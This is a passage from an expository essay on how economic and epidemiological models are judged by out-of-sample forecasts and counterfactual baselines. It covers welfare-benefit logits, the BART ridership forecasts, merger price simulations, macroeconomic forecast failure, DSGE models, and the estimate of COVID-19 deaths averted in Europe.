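| White women on welfare | 5.0% → 25.9% | 4.8% → 1.1% | 7.2% → 5.5% |
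| Black women on welfare | 23.9% → 57.9% | 24.9% → 9.6% | 24.9% → 20.4% |
| Hispanic women on welfare | 10.3% → 57.5% | 8.9% → 1.2% | 15.3% → 10.2% |
| White women working | 74.9% → 40.4% | 74.5% → 87.1% | 70.5% → 71.8% |
| Black women working | 56.0% → 23.3% | 55.3% → 75.1% | 59.5% → 62.9% |
| Hispanic women working | 62.2% → 15.6% | 63.8% → 83.6% | 58.0% → 61.2% |

The logit with state effects predicts that less generous benefits would make welfare far more common, and that Hispanic women would have an average of 5.1 children before age 28 instead of 1.5. Yet it is one of the two logits that had predicted Texas best.

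The state effects make this combination possible. Because each state has its own constant, the logit estimates the response to benefits only from changes over time within states. Benefits fell steeply between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s. Keane and Wolpin suggest that recessions or demographic shifts may have increased the number of claimants and led states to cut benefits. The logit would then associate lower benefits with more people on welfare.

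Suppose, for illustration, that Michigan cut its monthly benefit from $700 to $600 during a recession, and that welfare receipt rose from 20% to 22%. A linear version of the model would attribute a rise of 0.02 percentage points to each dollar of the cut. Suppose also that Texas pays $380 and that 8% of women there receive welfare. The fitted equations are

Michigan: receipt = 34 − 0.02 × benefit

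Texas: receipt = 15.6 − 0.02 × benefit.

The Texas equation gives the right figure, 15.6 − 7.6 = 8%, because its constant offsets the wrong slope. But if Michigan adopts Texas's benefit, its constant stays at 34 and its predicted receipt rises to 34 − 7.6 = 26.4%. The analyst cannot detect the wrong slope by comparing the Texas prediction with the actual 8%, because the analyst already used that figure to set Texas's constant.

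Expectations may also matter. Women who expect a rise in benefits to be followed by cuts may respond quite differently than they would to a permanent rise, so year-to-year changes can be a poor guide to the effect of switching to another state's system. Keane and Wolpin doubt that expectations alone could explain such large increases in welfare receipt.

The logit with state averages, which draws on permanent differences between states, predicts that welfare receipt would fall, but its other predictions are hard to believe. Among white women in their late twenties, it predicts that receipt would fall by 3.8 percentage points and work would rise by 12.2 points, so most of the new workers would have to be women who had not been claiming welfare. It also predicts less schooling, although women who expect to work for more of their lives have more reason to study.

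### Rejecting a model without an observed outcome

Nobody observed the five states with Texas's benefits, so Keane and Wolpin judged these predictions by theory. They expected welfare receipt to fall, work to rise by no more than welfare receipt fell, and schooling not to decline. Every logit that had passed the Texas test violated at least one of these expectations, and Keane and Wolpin came to regard those logits as unreliable for policy. The dynamic model met the expectations with small exceptions. In one exception, it predicted that work among black women in their late twenties would rise by 4.0 points and welfare receipt would fall by 3.6.

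This exercise is better evidence against the logits than for the dynamic model. Keane and Wolpin point out that the model's economic assumptions constrain it to give reasonable answers of this kind. If women in the model study partly to earn higher wages, cutting welfare will tend to increase their schooling, whether or not real women behave that way. The model and the expectations used to judge it come from the same theory, so their agreement is not an independent test. The case against the logit with state effects relies on much less theory. A smaller benefit gives women less reason to claim it, so it is hard to see why claims by Hispanic women would rise more than fivefold, as that logit predicts.

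The dynamic model's predictions for women aged 22 to 25 show why the Texas forecasts are also a less direct test of the response to benefits than they seem.

| Share of women on welfare | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five states, predicted | 7.2% | 24.9% | 15.3% |
| Five states with Texas's benefits, predicted | 5.5% | 20.4% | 10.2% |
| Texas, predicted | 1.6% | 13.0% | 4.9% |
| Texas, observed | 0.8% | 7.8% | 5.0% |

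For black women, the predicted figure for Texas is 11.9 points lower than for the five states, but giving the five states Texas's benefits lowers their predicted figure by only 4.5 points. For white women, benefits account for 1.7 of the 5.6-point difference, and for Hispanic women, 5.1 of 10.4. The rest must come from other differences between the samples, such as the women's backgrounds or tastes that vary by state. A model that got the response to benefits wrong could therefore still predict Texas well if it made an offsetting error about these other differences.

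Keane and Wolpin treat each test as a reason to gain or lose some confidence in a model that they acknowledge is "literally false". They suspect that most economists would have trusted the logits more at the outset, because the dynamic model relies on so many visible assumptions. They argue for holding every kind of model to the same standard. *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (Pathak and Shi, 2014) gives another example of simpler estimates failing under a new policy. Carrell, Sacerdote and West used regression estimates of how students influence one another to design new peer groups that were supposed to raise achievement. When they tried the groups in an experiment, the estimates predicted the results poorly.

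### Forecasting the use of a new railway

Other researchers have tested models on a change over time. In 1972, the economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues collected data on how people in the San Francisco area travelled before the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was available to them. They estimated logit models of the choice between driving alone, sharing a car and taking the bus, and used them to predict travel in 1975, after BART had begun running.

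Nobody in the 1972 data had chosen the train. A logit can still predict demand for it by treating each way of travelling as a bundle of attributes, such as time and cost, and estimating how much commuters care about each attribute. If Vⱼ is the attractiveness of option j, the probability of choosing it is

exp(Vⱼ) / Σ exp(Vᵢ),

where the sum covers all the options. The analyst calculates V for the train from its expected fares and travel times, then adds it to the sum. This is another case in which a policy changes people's options but, by assumption, not their preferences.

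In 2001, McFadden called the forecasts "quite accurate", especially compared with the official forecast of 1973, which used an aggregate model and gave BART 15% of commuting trips. He added that his team had been lucky, given the forecasts' standard errors. When standard errors are large, a close forecast is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. Suppose that a forecast of a railway's share has a standard error of 3 percentage points and turns out to be within half a point of the truth. An unbiased model would come that close about 13% of the time, and a model with a bias of 3 points would do so about 8% of the time.

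A forecast total can also be accurate because errors in its components cancel. In a simple logit with the same attributes for everyone, a new option takes the same proportion of users from each existing one. Suppose that 80% of commuters drive, 20% take the bus, and a new train attracts 10%. The logit implies that 8 points come from drivers and 2 from bus passengers. If the train appeals more to bus passengers, the true figures might be 4 and 6. The model would then forecast the train's share perfectly but predict twice the true reduction in traffic. McFadden later acknowledged that his team's methods for handling substitution between ways of travelling were inferior to newer ones.

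Accounts of the BART study also differ on whose travel the researchers compared. According to Pathak and Shi, the team predicted the 1975 behaviour of the same people they had studied in 1972, but Keane and Wolpin say the samples contained different individuals. If the samples were different, differences between the two groups of commuters could explain some of the error or accuracy.

### A pension offer and a change in welfare law

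Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) compared several models of retirement using a firm's offer of a pension bonus to older workers who left during a one-year window. They estimated each model on data from before the offer, forecast the offer's effect on departures, and checked the forecasts against what happened.

A temporary offer is a hard test of whether a model can predict when workers retire. Some of the workers who accept would have retired within a year or two anyway, so departures should rise during the window and fall afterwards. A model that treats the bonus as an ordinary increase in pensions might predict the rise but miss the fall. Researchers would detect this error only if they kept counting departures after the window closed.

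Keane and Moffitt (1998) ran a test in the opposite direction. They estimated a model of work and welfare on data from after a 1981 federal law significantly changed the rules of American welfare programmes, then used it to predict behaviour before the change. Of these designs, this is the closest to simulating a baseline for a policy already in force.

### Recording the forecast first

Pathak and Shi recorded their forecasts in January 2014, before families in Boston submitted their choices under a new school assignment system, so they could not adjust their models to fit the results. They also described their methods and the outcomes they would use to judge the forecasts.

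Boston had previously divided its elementary schools among three zones of about 25 schools each. Families could rank the schools in their zone, any others within a mile, and a few that served the whole city. The new plan gave each family its own list, including every school within a mile and the nearest schools in several tiers of quality. City officials had compared the proposed plans using earlier forecasts by Pathak and Shi, so the models had already influenced the policy.

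Pathak and Shi forecast the new choices by estimating families' preferences from past rankings. Suppose a family would have ranked schools A, B and C in that order, and the new list drops A and adds D. The old ranking implies that the family still prefers B to C. D's predicted position depends on its distance and other characteristics, and on how similar families have ranked schools like it.

This was a favourable setting for a structural model in several respects. The reform changed which schools families could choose much more than it changed the schools themselves. The full rankings also included families' second and third choices, not just their first. And since 2005, the assignment system had given families no reason to misstate their preferences, so the rankings were more likely to be sincere.

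But stated preferences might not be stable. Pathak and Shi cite a field experiment in Charlotte in which information easily swayed families' choices of school. In Boston, families could see their new list on a website with a map and a summary of each school. If this presentation affected their rankings, even an accurate model of past choices could mispredict the new ones.

Forecasting where children would end up is harder still, because a child's place also depends on who else applies. Applications for one kindergarten grade rose from 2,202 in 2011 to 2,599 in 2013. A researcher who knew every family's preferences but expected too few applicants would overestimate a child's chance of getting into a popular school. Repeating the forecast with the actual applicants therefore helps researchers judge a structural model fairly, because it shows how much of the error remains. Pathak and Shi also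 prepared forecasts from a statistical model that does not assume families maximise utility, to measure how much the economic theory adds.

### Predicting prices after a merger

Economists use similar demand models to predict whether a merger will raise prices. A typical simulation has three steps:

1. Estimate from past data how sales of each product respond to its own price and to rivals' prices.
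2. Work out the costs that would make the observed prices the most profitable ones, given an assumption about how the firms compete.
3. Solve for the most profitable prices when the merging firms have a single owner.

Suppose that two firms sell similar products, and that each firm's sales are

q = 90 − 2 × own price + rival's price.

Both firms charge 50. If each firm sets its price independently, 50 is the most profitable price only if the unit cost is 30. A merged firm with the same cost would charge (90 + 30)/2 = 60, so the simulation predicts a 20% price increase.

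But the firms might already be colluding. If they are and their unit cost is 10, then 50 is already the most profitable joint price, and the merger would change nothing. Without separate data on costs, both accounts fit the pre-merger prices and sales perfectly, but one predicts a post-merger price of 60 and the other 50. A holdout from the same period could not separate them, for the same reason it could not separate Sargent's two economists.

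A simulation can also fail because something else changes around the time of the merger, such as costs or demand. If merging cuts the unit cost from 30 to 20, the new price is 55 instead of 60. If demand also grows, raising the 90 in the sales equation to 94, the price at the old cost is 62. The analyst can check the role of demand by solving the model again with post-merger demand. Any remaining error points to costs, to how the firms compete, or to the estimated response to prices.

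Existing evidence on merger simulations is not encouraging. Pathak and Shi report that Peters (2006) found that structural simulations of airline mergers predicted later ticket prices poorly. Ashenfelter and Hosken (2008) argued that structural estimates differ markedly from those of more transparent before-and-after comparisons. Einav and Levin (2010) agreed that economists should study more past mergers, but doubted that the results of particular mergers carry over to others. If they don't, a single test can't establish how well a model will predict other mergers. A model might predict prices well after a merger that left costs unchanged, then fail when the next merger lowers them.

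### Larger changes and weaker controls

Todd and Wolpin note that the expense of trials limits how much researchers can vary a policy and how long people are exposed to it. Policy differences between places can be much larger and last much longer. The average benefit in Texas was 42% lower than in Michigan, and the difference persisted for decades, so women could take it into account when making decisions about school and children. A small trial of a more generous benefit would have trouble reproducing such long-term expectations.

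Changes outside trials can also affect whole markets. A new railway reduces road traffic, which makes driving more attractive again, and a merger gives rival firms a reason to change their prices. Researchers have therefore tested models of entire industries on holdout data from a different regime. *Dynamic Quality Ladder Model Predictions in Nonrandom Holdout Samples* (Xu, Silva-Risso and Wilbur, 2018) does this for the car industry.

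The disadvantage of these tests is that the policy is not randomly assigned. Keane and Wolpin observe that when researchers compare periods, other influences on behaviour may also have changed, and the researchers are then testing both the model and the assumption that the policy change was exogenous. For instance, if petrol prices rose between a travel survey and the opening of a railway, a model that assumed constant prices could underpredict train use even if it described commuters' preferences correctly. If it instead overestimated the appeal of trains, the two errors could offset each other and make the model look accurate.

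Several simultaneous policy changes can help separate these explanations. Keane and Wolpin proposed testing their model on the American welfare reforms of the 1990s, which introduced work requirements and time limits on benefits that varied widely between states. A strong national economy would tend to make the model underpredict work everywhere. If the model were wrong about the response to time limits, its errors should instead be larger in states with stricter limits. The test would still be imperfect, because economic and social conditions also changed differently across states.

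## The forecasting record of macroeconomic models used for policy

Researchers who study welfare can compare states that set different rules. A central bank usually sets one interest rate for a whole country, so economists who model its decisions have few such comparisons to test their models with. They have often relied on forecasting records instead.

### Forecasting after a level shift

Suppose that output depends on the interest rate r, which the central bank sets:

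output = 100 − 2r.

The rate is 5, so output is 90. Then an event unrelated to the interest rate, such as the loss of an export market, permanently lowers output by 5, to 85. An economist who keeps using the equation forecasts 90 and misses by 5 every period. A forecaster who repeats the last observed figure misses only once, by 5.

If the bank now raises r to 6, output falls by 2, to 83. The equation predicts a fall from 90 to 88, so it gets the effect right even though both levels are wrong. The last-value forecast does not include the interest rate, so it implies that raising the rate has no effect.

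Hendry and Mizon (2001), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts*, argue on these grounds that economists should not choose policy models by forecast accuracy. The loss of the export market is a *level shift*, a change in the average level of a series rather than in its response to other variables. After an unforeseen level shift, accuracy depends mostly on how quickly a method adapts to the new level. A method that adapts quickly can therefore forecast best even if it is useless for policy, while a model that describes the effects of policy correctly may forecast badly.

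Their main example is the UK Banking Act of 1984, which allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts. Over the next couple of years, holdings of M1, a measure of money that includes these accounts, rose by more than 40%. Economists had measured the cost of holding money by the interest available on other assets, and their equations failed badly after 1985. When they subtracted the interest that current accounts now paid, the same equations held steady. People's response to the cost of holding money had not changed, but economists had been measuring that cost wrongly. Forecasters who assumed that money would grow at the same rate as in the previous period avoided the failure without knowing its cause.

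Much smaller shifts can reverse a ranking. Hendry and Mizon note that an estimated equation's typical error is 0.5% to 1.5% of the variable's level, so a level shift of more than 2% is enough for the simple method to forecast better at short horizons.

An economist can also improve a forecast without learning anything new about the economy. In *Deciding between alternative approaches in macroeconomics*, Hendry (2018) forecast annual growth in Japanese exports from 2008 to 2011, a period that began with a collapse in trade. An equation estimated on earlier data had a mean squared error of 0.56, because its forecasts kept returning to the old average. Hendry then used the same estimated coefficient to forecast changes from the latest figure, and the error fell to 0.29.

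The ranking also depends on how often forecasters restart from the latest data. *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (Hendry, 2000) describes Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen's study of the Norwegian central bank's model. Over a single horizon of twelve quarters, the bank's model forecast well and a method that repeated the latest growth rate did worst. When the researchers split the same twelve quarters into three periods of four, the simple method came first more often than any other, because it could start from the new level after each shift.

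### What a level shift does to each kind of baseline

Suppose the bank raises r from 5 to 6 just as the export market disappears, and output falls from 90 to 83. An analyst who uses an earlier forecast of 90 as the baseline estimates an effect of −7 instead of −2. Repeating the last value would not help, because it was also 90. As Hendry and Mizon stress, no forecasting method protects against an unforeseen shift that happens after the forecast is made.

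Solving the equation gives 88 with the rate rise and 90 without it. The difference of −2 is the correct effect because both simulations omit the same loss of 5, which cancels out in the subtraction.

The shift remains in the estimate if the analyst subtracts the simulated baseline from observed output, since 83 − 90 is again −7. To correct this, the analyst can add the equation's current error to the baseline. The equation predicts 88 at the new rate and output is 83, so the error is −5, the corrected baseline is 85 and the estimated effect is −2. Forecasters make similar adjustments, called intercept corrections, to bring a model back in line with recent data. These corrections improve the model's forecasts but do not change its predicted response to policy.

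Hendry and Mizon use the same idea to improve forecasts. Imagine that a finance minister sees a forecast, changes policy because of it, and then hears that the forecast has not changed. Their solution is to take the forecast from the method that adapts best and the effect of the new policy from the economic model. If the bank raises the rate to 6 some time after the export market has gone, the methods compare as follows:

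| Method | Forecast of output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 85 | 2 too high |
| Use the equation | 88 | 5 too high |
| Average the two forecasts | 86.5 | 3.5 too high |
| Last value plus the equation's estimate of the effect | 83 | None |

The combination works perfectly here because the equation's response is correct, but an imperfect estimate can also help. If the true effect is −2, any estimate between −4 and 0 is closer to it than the zero implied by the last-value forecast.

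This assumes that the fall in output was unrelated to the interest rate. Suppose instead that output had become 100 − 3r, perhaps because firms had taken on more debt. At a rate of 5, output would still be 85 and every forecast error would be the same, but raising the rate to 6 would now lower output by 3. While the rate stays at 5, an economist cannot tell from the forecasting record which change occurred, and so needs evidence about why the forecasts failed to justify using the old response. In the British case, the new law provided that evidence. Hendry and Mizon accept that a policy model is invalid if it has the wrong causes, if its relations are not autonomous in Haavelmo's sense, or if its parameters change with the policy.

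### The record of estimated general-equilibrium models

Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models derive the behaviour of the economy from the decisions of forward-looking households and firms. Economists first used them mainly for hypothetical policy experiments. That changed when Frank Smets and Raf Wouters estimated a larger version and found that it forecast well compared with statistical models. Central banks then built similar models, and their staff reported similar results. In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) write that the Federal Reserve Board's DSGE forecasts were competitive with its official forecasts and often better. In a separate summary, they write that economists took this success as evidence that the models reliably captured the dynamics in the data.

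Edge and Gürkaynak tested the Smets–Wouters DSGE model on American data from 1992 to 2006. They compared its forecasts with the Greenbook, the forecast that Federal Reserve staff prepare for each policy meeting, and with those of a Bayesian vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each of seven series from the recent past of all seven. They re-estimated both models at each Greenbook date, using only the data available at the time. The Smets–Wouters model's typical errors were similar to those of the other two forecasts and often smaller.

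However, all three did poorly in absolute terms. They had some success in estimating growth and inflation for the current quarter, but almost none from the next quarter onwards, and combining them helped little.

Economists usually compare forecasting methods by the ratio of their errors, which can hide a failure common to all the methods. Suppose quarterly inflation varies unpredictably around its average with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points. If a DSGE model has a typical error of 0.26 and the official forecast has one of 0.29, the ratio is 0.9, and the model appears 10% better. But always forecasting the average would produce a smaller error than either, 0.25.

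Later comparisons did not settle the ranking. Del Negro and Schorfheide, in *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*, compared the Smets–Wouters model with the Greenbook and with Blue Chip, a survey of private forecasters, using data up to 2011. They suggested that the DSGE forecast should become the benchmark for such comparisons. Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, compared the same model with several statistical ones. They found that no single method was best and that none of the forecasts was efficient, meaning that forecasters could have used available information to reduce the errors.

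The Great Recession was a harder test. Edge and Gürkaynak found that forecasts based on human judgment adapted to it faster than the models. Del Negro and Schorfheide tested a version of the Smets–Wouters model that included financial frictions and used data on interest-rate spreads, and found that its forecasts of the recession compared well with Blue Chip forecasts. This is a reason to include finance in a model, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded before the recession, because economists already knew what kind of crisis it had been when they made this comparison.

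### Why successful policy makes inflation hard to forecast

Edge and Gürkaynak argue that a DSGE model's poor forecasts of inflation need not count against it, because such models themselves often imply that inflation is hard to forecast under strong monetary policy. To see why, suppose that

inflation = 2 + d − p + e,

where d is demand pressure that everyone can see coming, p is the reduction in inflation caused by the central bank's response, and e is unpredictable. Let d and e be independent, each with a variance of 1.

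If the bank does nothing, p is 0 and inflation has a variance of 2. An economist who knows the equation can predict d and so explain half of this variance. If the bank offsets demand pressure completely, p equals d and inflation is 2 + e. The best forecast is then always 2, and the economist explains none of the variance, even though the equation is still correct.

A second economist, who believes that neither demand nor monetary policy affects inflation, would also forecast 2 every time and have the same errors. But the first economist believes the variance of inflation would have been twice as high without the bank's response, while the second believes it would have been the same. Similarly, the records of a driver who keeps a steady speed uphill don't show the effect of the pedal.

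Edge and Gürkaynak's sample lies within the Great Moderation, a period of unusually stable growth and inflation that began in the mid-1980s. James Stock and Mark Watson had found that the forecastable part of American inflation shrank during these years. Edge and Gürkaynak conclude that forecasting ability in this period is a poor way to judge models, and that a model that cannot forecast inflation may still give reasonable counterfactuals. They lacked the data to check whether DSGE models forecast better before the Great Moderation, as their explanation suggests.

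The argument answers one criticism of a model but gives no reason to believe the model, since the second economist could use the same defence. It also applies only to errors that are sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The bank's success in offsetting foreseeable pressures does not adequately explain why a model would predict too much inflation year after year.

### Whether structural parameters stayed the same

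Economists can also test directly whether a model's parameters stay stable when policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer did this in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (1999) for small models of inflation, output and the Federal Reserve's interest rate. In the forward-looking models, based on theories of optimising households and firms, inflation and output depend on their expected future values. In the backward-looking model, they depend only on the past, so the Lucas critique applies to it most directly.

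Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979, and the bank changed its operating procedures that October. Estrella and Fuhrer estimated each model on data from 1966 to 1997, first letting the parameters for inflation and output change in October 1979 and then holding them fixed. If a model fits much better when the parameters can change, the parameters are probably not stable. The table gives p-values, so a low figure is evidence of instability.

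| Model | Break in 1979 | Breaks in 1979, 1982 and 1987 | Break at an unknown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| Forward-looking | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Forward-looking with persistent shocks | 0.0015 | 0.013 | below 0.001 |

The models built to withstand a change of policy did worse than the backward-looking model, which was not. The result for the third model is less certain, because its p-value for the 1979 break rises to 0.11 after a sample-size adjustment. The backward-looking model is not clearly stable either, since the test rejects its stability when the researchers search for the break date instead of fixing it in advance.

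For the simpler forward-looking model, the rejection came entirely from shifts in the intercepts. When Estrella and Fuhrer let the intercepts change and tested only the slopes, they no longer found significant instability. By Hendry and Mizon's reasoning, an intercept shift alone need not make a model's policy responses wrong. But the test is weak evidence that the slopes were stable, because the model fitted so badly that the test had little chance of detecting a change in them. After 1979, the correlation between its inflation predictions and actual inflation was −0.90, compared with 0.93 for the backward-looking model.

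Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, asked why backward-looking models look stable if people look ahead. He simulated economies in which expectations matter and the central bank changes its rule halfway through, after 120 quarters. He based the changes on estimates of the Federal Reserve's past behavior. In one set of estimates, the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by 0.81 points for each point of inflation before 1980 and by 1.53 points after 1987. Rudebusch had to increase some of the estimated responses to keep the simulated economies stable.

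He then fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data and tested whether its parameters were stable, although they must have changed. A 5% test rejects a truly stable model 5% of the time. In these economies, it rejected stability 6% of the time in the median case and 15.8% at most. A model that is not structural therefore passes about 94% of the time in the median case, so passing hardly raises the probability that a backward-looking model is structural.

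Rudebusch also found that the estimated parameters moved very little, so the test was not missing large changes. This is mildly reassuring for using a backward-looking model to study policy changes of the size seen in the past. But the parameters moved more when he made the economy more sensitive to interest rates, and he left out shifts in the intercepts, such as those a lower inflation target might cause.

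Large changes in policy responses can also go undetected. Hendry (2000) simulated two related series for 120 periods and changed the sign of three of the four coefficients that linked them to their past values, while keeping their average levels constant. A test for the change detected it less than 25% of the time, even when the date of the change was known. A model fitted to the whole sample gave misleading estimates of how the series respond to a shock, sometimes with the wrong sign.

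In the interest-rate example, suppose that the effect of a one-point rise changes from −2 to −3, but output at a rate of 5 stays at 90. The equation changes from 90 − 2(r − 5) to 90 − 3(r − 5). If the rate stays between 4.5 and 5.5, the old equation's forecasts are off by at most 0.5. A forecaster might therefore not notice that the effect of monetary policy has grown by 50%, though they would notice the loss of an export market at once.

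### When forecast failure does matter for policy

In *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016) compare forecast failure to the Apollo 13 mission, in which an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon. The forecast of a landing failed, but Newton's laws still held, and NASA used them to bring the crew home. However, the mission plan based on the forecast was no longer valid. Central banks similarly publish forecasts with a narrative that explains them and often justifies a decision. Castle and colleagues call this combination a "forediction" and argue that when the forecast fails, the narrative and the decision usually fail with it.

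In the earlier example, suppose the bank wants output to be 88 and does not know that the export market has gone. The equation predicts 90 at the current rate of 5, so the bank raises the rate to 6. Output falls from 85 to 83. The bank was right that the rise would lower output by 2, but to reach 88 it should have cut the rate by 1.5. A model can therefore estimate the effect of a policy correctly and still lead to the wrong policy because its forecast of the level is wrong.

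Such errors can lead to harmful policy. Sinclair, Tien and Gamber, cited by Castle and colleagues, found that the Greenbook predicted too much growth and inflation in 2007–08. They calculate that the resulting policy was too tight and reduced real growth by almost 1.5 percentage points.

If a forecast fails because the latest data were wrong, Castle and colleagues would discard the narrative and the decision but keep the model. If it fails because the model was misspecified, they would generally discard all three.

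A policy change can also reveal an error in the estimated response to policy that did not show up in earlier forecasts. Suppose output is 90 − 3(r − 5), where r is the interest rate, but the bank still believes it is 90 − 2(r − 5). If the bank raises the rate to 7 and keeps it there, it expects output of 86 but gets 84 in every period. A persistent error that begins when the policy changes is therefore better evidence against the estimated response than one that began earlier, although another shock could have occurred at the same time.

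Castle and colleagues propose a way to look for this problem before the next policy change:

1. Find the dates at which the policy variable, such as the interest rate, shifted to a new average level.
2. Add an indicator for each shift to the equation for the outcome, which already includes the policy variable.
3. Test whether the indicators help to explain the outcome.

If the equation holds under every policy, the interest rate should already account for the effects of its own shifts, and the indicators should explain nothing more. In simulations with 100 observations, the test almost always detected a substantial failure when the policy variable had shifted by two standard deviations. It detected a small failure only 13% of the time when the shift was one standard deviation. The test also works only if the bank has shifted its policy in the past.

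### Counterfactuals from measured responses to policy

These tests all start with a complete model and look for signs that it is wrong. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, instead start with measured effects of policy. They prove that, in a broad family of linear macroeconomic models, an analyst can use the effects of two kinds of departure from the existing policy rule, surprise changes now and news today about future changes, to work out what would happen under a different rule.

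For illustration, suppose that an oil shock hits and the central bank raises its interest rate by one point for two years. The analyst wants to know what would have happened if the bank had kept the rate constant, and has the following estimates:

| | Rate, this year | Rate, next year | Output, this year | Output, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the existing rule | +1 | +1 | −4 | −3 |
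| Surprise rise | +1 | +0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| News of a rise next year | 0 | +1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Oil shock with a constant rate | 0 | 0 | −1.75 | −1.25 |

To get the last row, the analyst subtracts the second row and half of the third from the first. This removes the rise in interest rates from both years. The same subtraction for output gives falls of 1.75 and 1.25 instead of 4 and 3.

The third row relates to the Lucas critique. An analyst who used only surprises would cancel this year's rise with one surprise cut and the rest of next year's rise with another. They would estimate that output falls by 2 and 1, because their calculation leaves out how people respond today to the lower rate they expect next year. The response to news includes that effect.

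The method assumes that people care about a policy rule only because of the path of policy it leads them to expect. It would fail, for example, if a new rule also changed how they interpreted the bank's intentions. Because the models are linear, the method also assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size. Finally, the measured shocks must be real surprises. If the bank raises its rate because it foresees a boom, the estimated effect on output will be too small, for the same reason that the estimated effect of price on sales is too small when prices are endogenous.

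Evidence on policy news is also scarcer than the theorem requires, since a full counterfactual may need the effects of announcements about many future dates. McKay and Wolf discuss ways to proceed with limited evidence. A structural model can supply the responses that nobody has measured. The relevant test is then whether it reproduces measured responses, preferably including some that researchers did not use to estimate it. By Marschak's maxim, the model needs to be right only about what the counterfactual uses.

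Forecast accuracy still matters for the first row of the table, the path of the economy under the existing rule. If the analyst's forecast of output after the oil shock is one point too low, predicted output with a constant rate will also be one point too low. But the estimated difference between the two policies will not change, because it comes entirely from the second and third rows.

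## Disputed baselines for epidemic deaths and forest loss

Two baselines outside economics have had unusual public influence. One is the simulated baseline behind the estimate that government interventions prevented about three million COVID-19 deaths in Europe by May 2020. The other is the forecast of how much forest would be lost without a conservation project's protection, which determines how many carbon credits the project can sell.

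### Three million deaths averted

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, studied 11 countries up to 4 May 2020. The interventions were school closures, bans on public events, isolation of the sick, advice to keep a distance, and lockdowns. Most infections went unrecorded, so the researchers, most of them at Imperial College London, worked backwards from deaths. Their central quantity was the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. They proceeded as follows:

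1. Give each country a starting value of R, called R₀, and let each intervention cut R by a fixed percentage from the day it begins.
2. Calculate each day's new infections from R and the infections of previous days.
3. Calculate deaths from infections, using an assumed fatality rate and an assumed delay between infection and death.
4. Estimate R₀ and the effects of the interventions by matching the recorded deaths in all 11 countries at once.
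5. Solve the model again with R held at R₀ throughout, and subtract the deaths in the fitted model from the deaths in this simulation.

The equation for the first step is

R = R₀ × exp(−α₁I₁ − … − α₆I₆ − βL).

Five of the I variables stand for individual interventions and the sixth for the start of any government action. Each equals 1 once the measure it stands for has begun and 0 before. The effects α are the same in every country. L equals 1 once a country's last intervention has begun, and its effect β can differ between countries. *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) describes a slightly different version for 14 countries, in which the country-specific effect is that of lockdown. In that version, an infected person infects others after 6.5 days on average, and those who die do so about 23 days after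 infection.

In the 11 countries, R fell from an average of 3.8 to 0.66, a reduction of 82%. The model attributed nearly all of this to lockdown, which it estimated to reduce R by 81% (95% interval 75% to 87%). It estimated that 3.1 million deaths were averted (interval 2.8 to 3.5 million). The countries had reported 128,928 deaths. According to *The coronavirus response*, readers had accessed the paper 250,000 times by June 2020, and the Belgian state reportedly cited it in a legal case as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

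Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If R stays at 3.8 and only immunity slows the virus, about 97% of people eventually catch it. Adding the reported deaths to the deaths averted gives about 3.2 million, or 0.9% of the 375 million people in the 11 countries. The baseline is therefore close to the number of deaths expected if almost everyone were infected and around 1% of them died. The interval covers uncertainty about the model's estimated parameters, but not about whether R would have stayed at R₀.

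### A forecast made with the interventions in place

Flaxman and colleagues tested the model by withholding 14 days of deaths and forecasting them. They describe its predictions as valid over short horizons. Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) explain in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* that the withheld days were the last 14 in every country, so this was a same-regime holdout.

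The delay between infection and death makes the test even easier. Under the delays in the technical description, only about a sixth of deaths occur within 14 days of infection, so nearly everyone who died during the withheld fortnight was infected before it began. A forecaster could predict most of those deaths from past infections, without knowing much about current transmission or anything about what would have happened without interventions.

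A longer forecast would test current transmission but not the baseline. Suppose 1,000 people have just been infected, each round of infection takes 6.5 days, and 1% of infected people die. Interventions and voluntary caution have together cut R from 3 to 0.7. Over the next six rounds, about 2,060 more people catch the virus, and 21 of them eventually die. Three epidemiologists agree on all of this but disagree about how cautious people would have been without government orders.

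| R without interventions | New infections without interventions | Resulting deaths | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no voluntary caution) | 1,092,000 | 10,920 | 10,899 |
| 1.5 | 31,200 | 312 | 291 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 60 | 39 |

While the interventions last, the three make identical forecasts. Their estimates of deaths averted differ by a factor of about 280, because infections compound.

Flaxman and colleagues called the simulation without interventions "illustrative only" and wrote that R would probably have fallen even without government action, so the model would overestimate deaths in the baseline. They also noted that overwhelmed hospitals would have raised the fatality rate, which would make the model underestimate deaths. They considered the estimate plausible because it changed little when they varied the assumed delays. But they kept R at its starting value in all those variations,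 so this check did not account for voluntary caution.

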